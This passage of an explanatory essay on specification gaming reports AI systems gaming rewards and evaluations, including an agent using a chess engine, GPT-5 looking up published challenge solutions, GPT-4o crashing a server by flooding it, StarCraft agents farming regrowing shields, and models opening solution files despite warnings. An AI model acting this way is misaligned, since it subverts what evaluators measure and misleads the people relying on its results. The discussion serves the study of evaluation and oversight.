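| What a reasonable reader would understand | Disputed | Violation | Probably a violation |
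| What the system says | Not known | Depends on the system, and may be false | Could truthfully say that the bank failed as forecast |
| Whether it concealed the act | Left out of the final answer | The photograph conceals the theft | Nothing concealed |

The photograph is the clearest case, because no sensible reader would think the owners wanted a picture of a diamond. But asking the system is least reliable in cases like this. The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about would report that the diamond was safe, and the simulated hand that faked a grasp had no way to answer questions.

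The test for concealment fails completely in the oracle case, because the forecast is in the newspaper, the bank really does fail, and anyone can check both. The owners' intentions are not much more helpful. They asked for accuracy, and the forecast is only slightly off. They would object to its effect on the bank, but they may never have considered that effect, and even an honest forecast can have it.

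### How contracts deal with gaps

Lawyers and economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. No contract covers every situation, because the parties can't foresee them all and writing down even those they do foresee would take too long. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the objectives that people give AI systems to these incomplete contracts. They point out that contracts between people work despite their gaps because culture and law supply implied terms, which bind the parties although nobody wrote them down.

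Suppose the vault's owners hired a human guard under a contract that required only that the camera show a diamond at all times. A guard who let a thief in and taped a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera would have kept to the wording. No court would accept this as a defence, and hardly any guard would expect it to. People work out the missing term, that the diamond must be there, from what they know about vaults, jobs and honest dealing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to study how to build AI that can connect a contract with the norms around it, as people do.

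The chess case is harder than the vault because implied terms come from a community's habits, and chess players and programmers have different habits. The oracle's owners could borrow a norm from people in a similar position, such as bank supervisors. A supervisor who privately expected a bank to fail would think hard before telling a newspaper, even if the job description didn't mention newspapers.

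Courts also have the advantage of filling the gap after a dispute has arisen, when they can hear both sides and know what happened. An AI system has to fill it before acting, often with nobody to ask, and a mistake may be hard to undo.

### The evaluator's line

Evaluators have to decide which results to count without waiting for a theory of intent. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published its approach in Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Under this approach, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement".

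This definition leaves out the model's state of mind. An unintended solution spoils a measurement just as much if the model found it in good faith. NIST's *Background* to the guidance does not limit cheating to breaches of explicit rules, nor does it ask whether the model should have understood what its evaluators expected. It treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue.

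CAISI distinguishes two forms of cheating. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. GPT-5, for example, searched the internet for published solutions to hacking challenges and submitted the secret text it found. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. GPT-4o was supposed to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular software flaw, but instead flooded the server with random data until it went down. On that benchmark, at least 4.8% of the recorded runs succeeded by cheating.

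By this standard, Astra cheated at chess if the evaluators meant to measure its unaided play. If they had wanted to know whether an agent with a computer can beat a chess program by any means, the same 20 games would have been a valid result. The definition also covers the oracle, which the test for concealment did not. The oracle's owners use its score to measure how well it predicts events, but the score is good partly because the oracle causes them.

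The definition requires evaluators to know what they intend and say so. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that prompts state every rule the evaluators will enforce, and no others. Otherwise, a test of skill partly measures how each model treats ambiguous rules. CAISI found such faults in its own prompts. One had told models not to look up additional details about a software flaw, although CAISI considered it fair for them to download the program's source code, as human researchers often would. The new rule permits the download and forbids looking up analyses of the flaw. Under another new rule, crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. Hoang made the same kind of repair by changing "your ability" to "your own reasoning".

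Clearer rules don't remove the need for judgement. CAISI used AI reviewers to search its records for cheating, and at first it deliberately had them flag too much. For instance, they were told to flag every successful solution that differed from the intended one, a rule that would have flagged Move 37. People then had to review the flagged cases and decide which were cheating.

### Who is at fault?

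Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Many of the older cases support this view. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. Some units' shields grew back, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. These agents had access to the designers' purpose only through the reward, so blaming them would be pointless, and the designers had to fix the reward.

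Blaming the specifier is less convincing when the system can understand what the specifier meant. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about chess, examinations and what people usually want from both. If it understands the purpose and ignores it, better wording closes one loophole, but the system will look for another. The specifier may still have been careless, so both can be at fault.

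Developers can try to tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate violation by stating the purpose plainly and checking whether the behaviour changes, as Astra's did. Roth and colleagues tested five other models on three puzzles and found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them in every model but did not eliminate them. Ambiguity in the task can't explain why a capable model opens a solution file after such a warning. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that intent may still be impossible to establish, because an agent may open a file out of curiosity and a weaker model may trigger a bug without noticing.

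Good behaviour can also depend on how instructions are worded. In Zhang's impossible repair tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 never edited the protected file. It reported the problem to a human in every run with strict instructions and no misleading messages, but in none of the seven runs where the instructions told it to stop if a test was flawed.

Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, compares a system that needs such exact instructions to a genie that grants wishes literally. Hoang could try 41 wordings because losing a game of chess does no harm. Someone who gives an agent a real task can't test every phrasing and has to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. So even if Astra misread the prompt in good faith, its users have a problem, though a different one than if it had understood.

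Hoang wants experiments that separate a failure to infer an unstated rule from a decision to break a known one. For the chess test, one could show Astra the original prompt without starting a game and ask whether "your ability" allows the use of an engine. If its answer is usually no, but it uses the engine when it plays, the ambiguity of the phrase does little to excuse its behavior. If its answer is yes, the evaluators should rewrite the prompt before concluding that Astra broke a rule.
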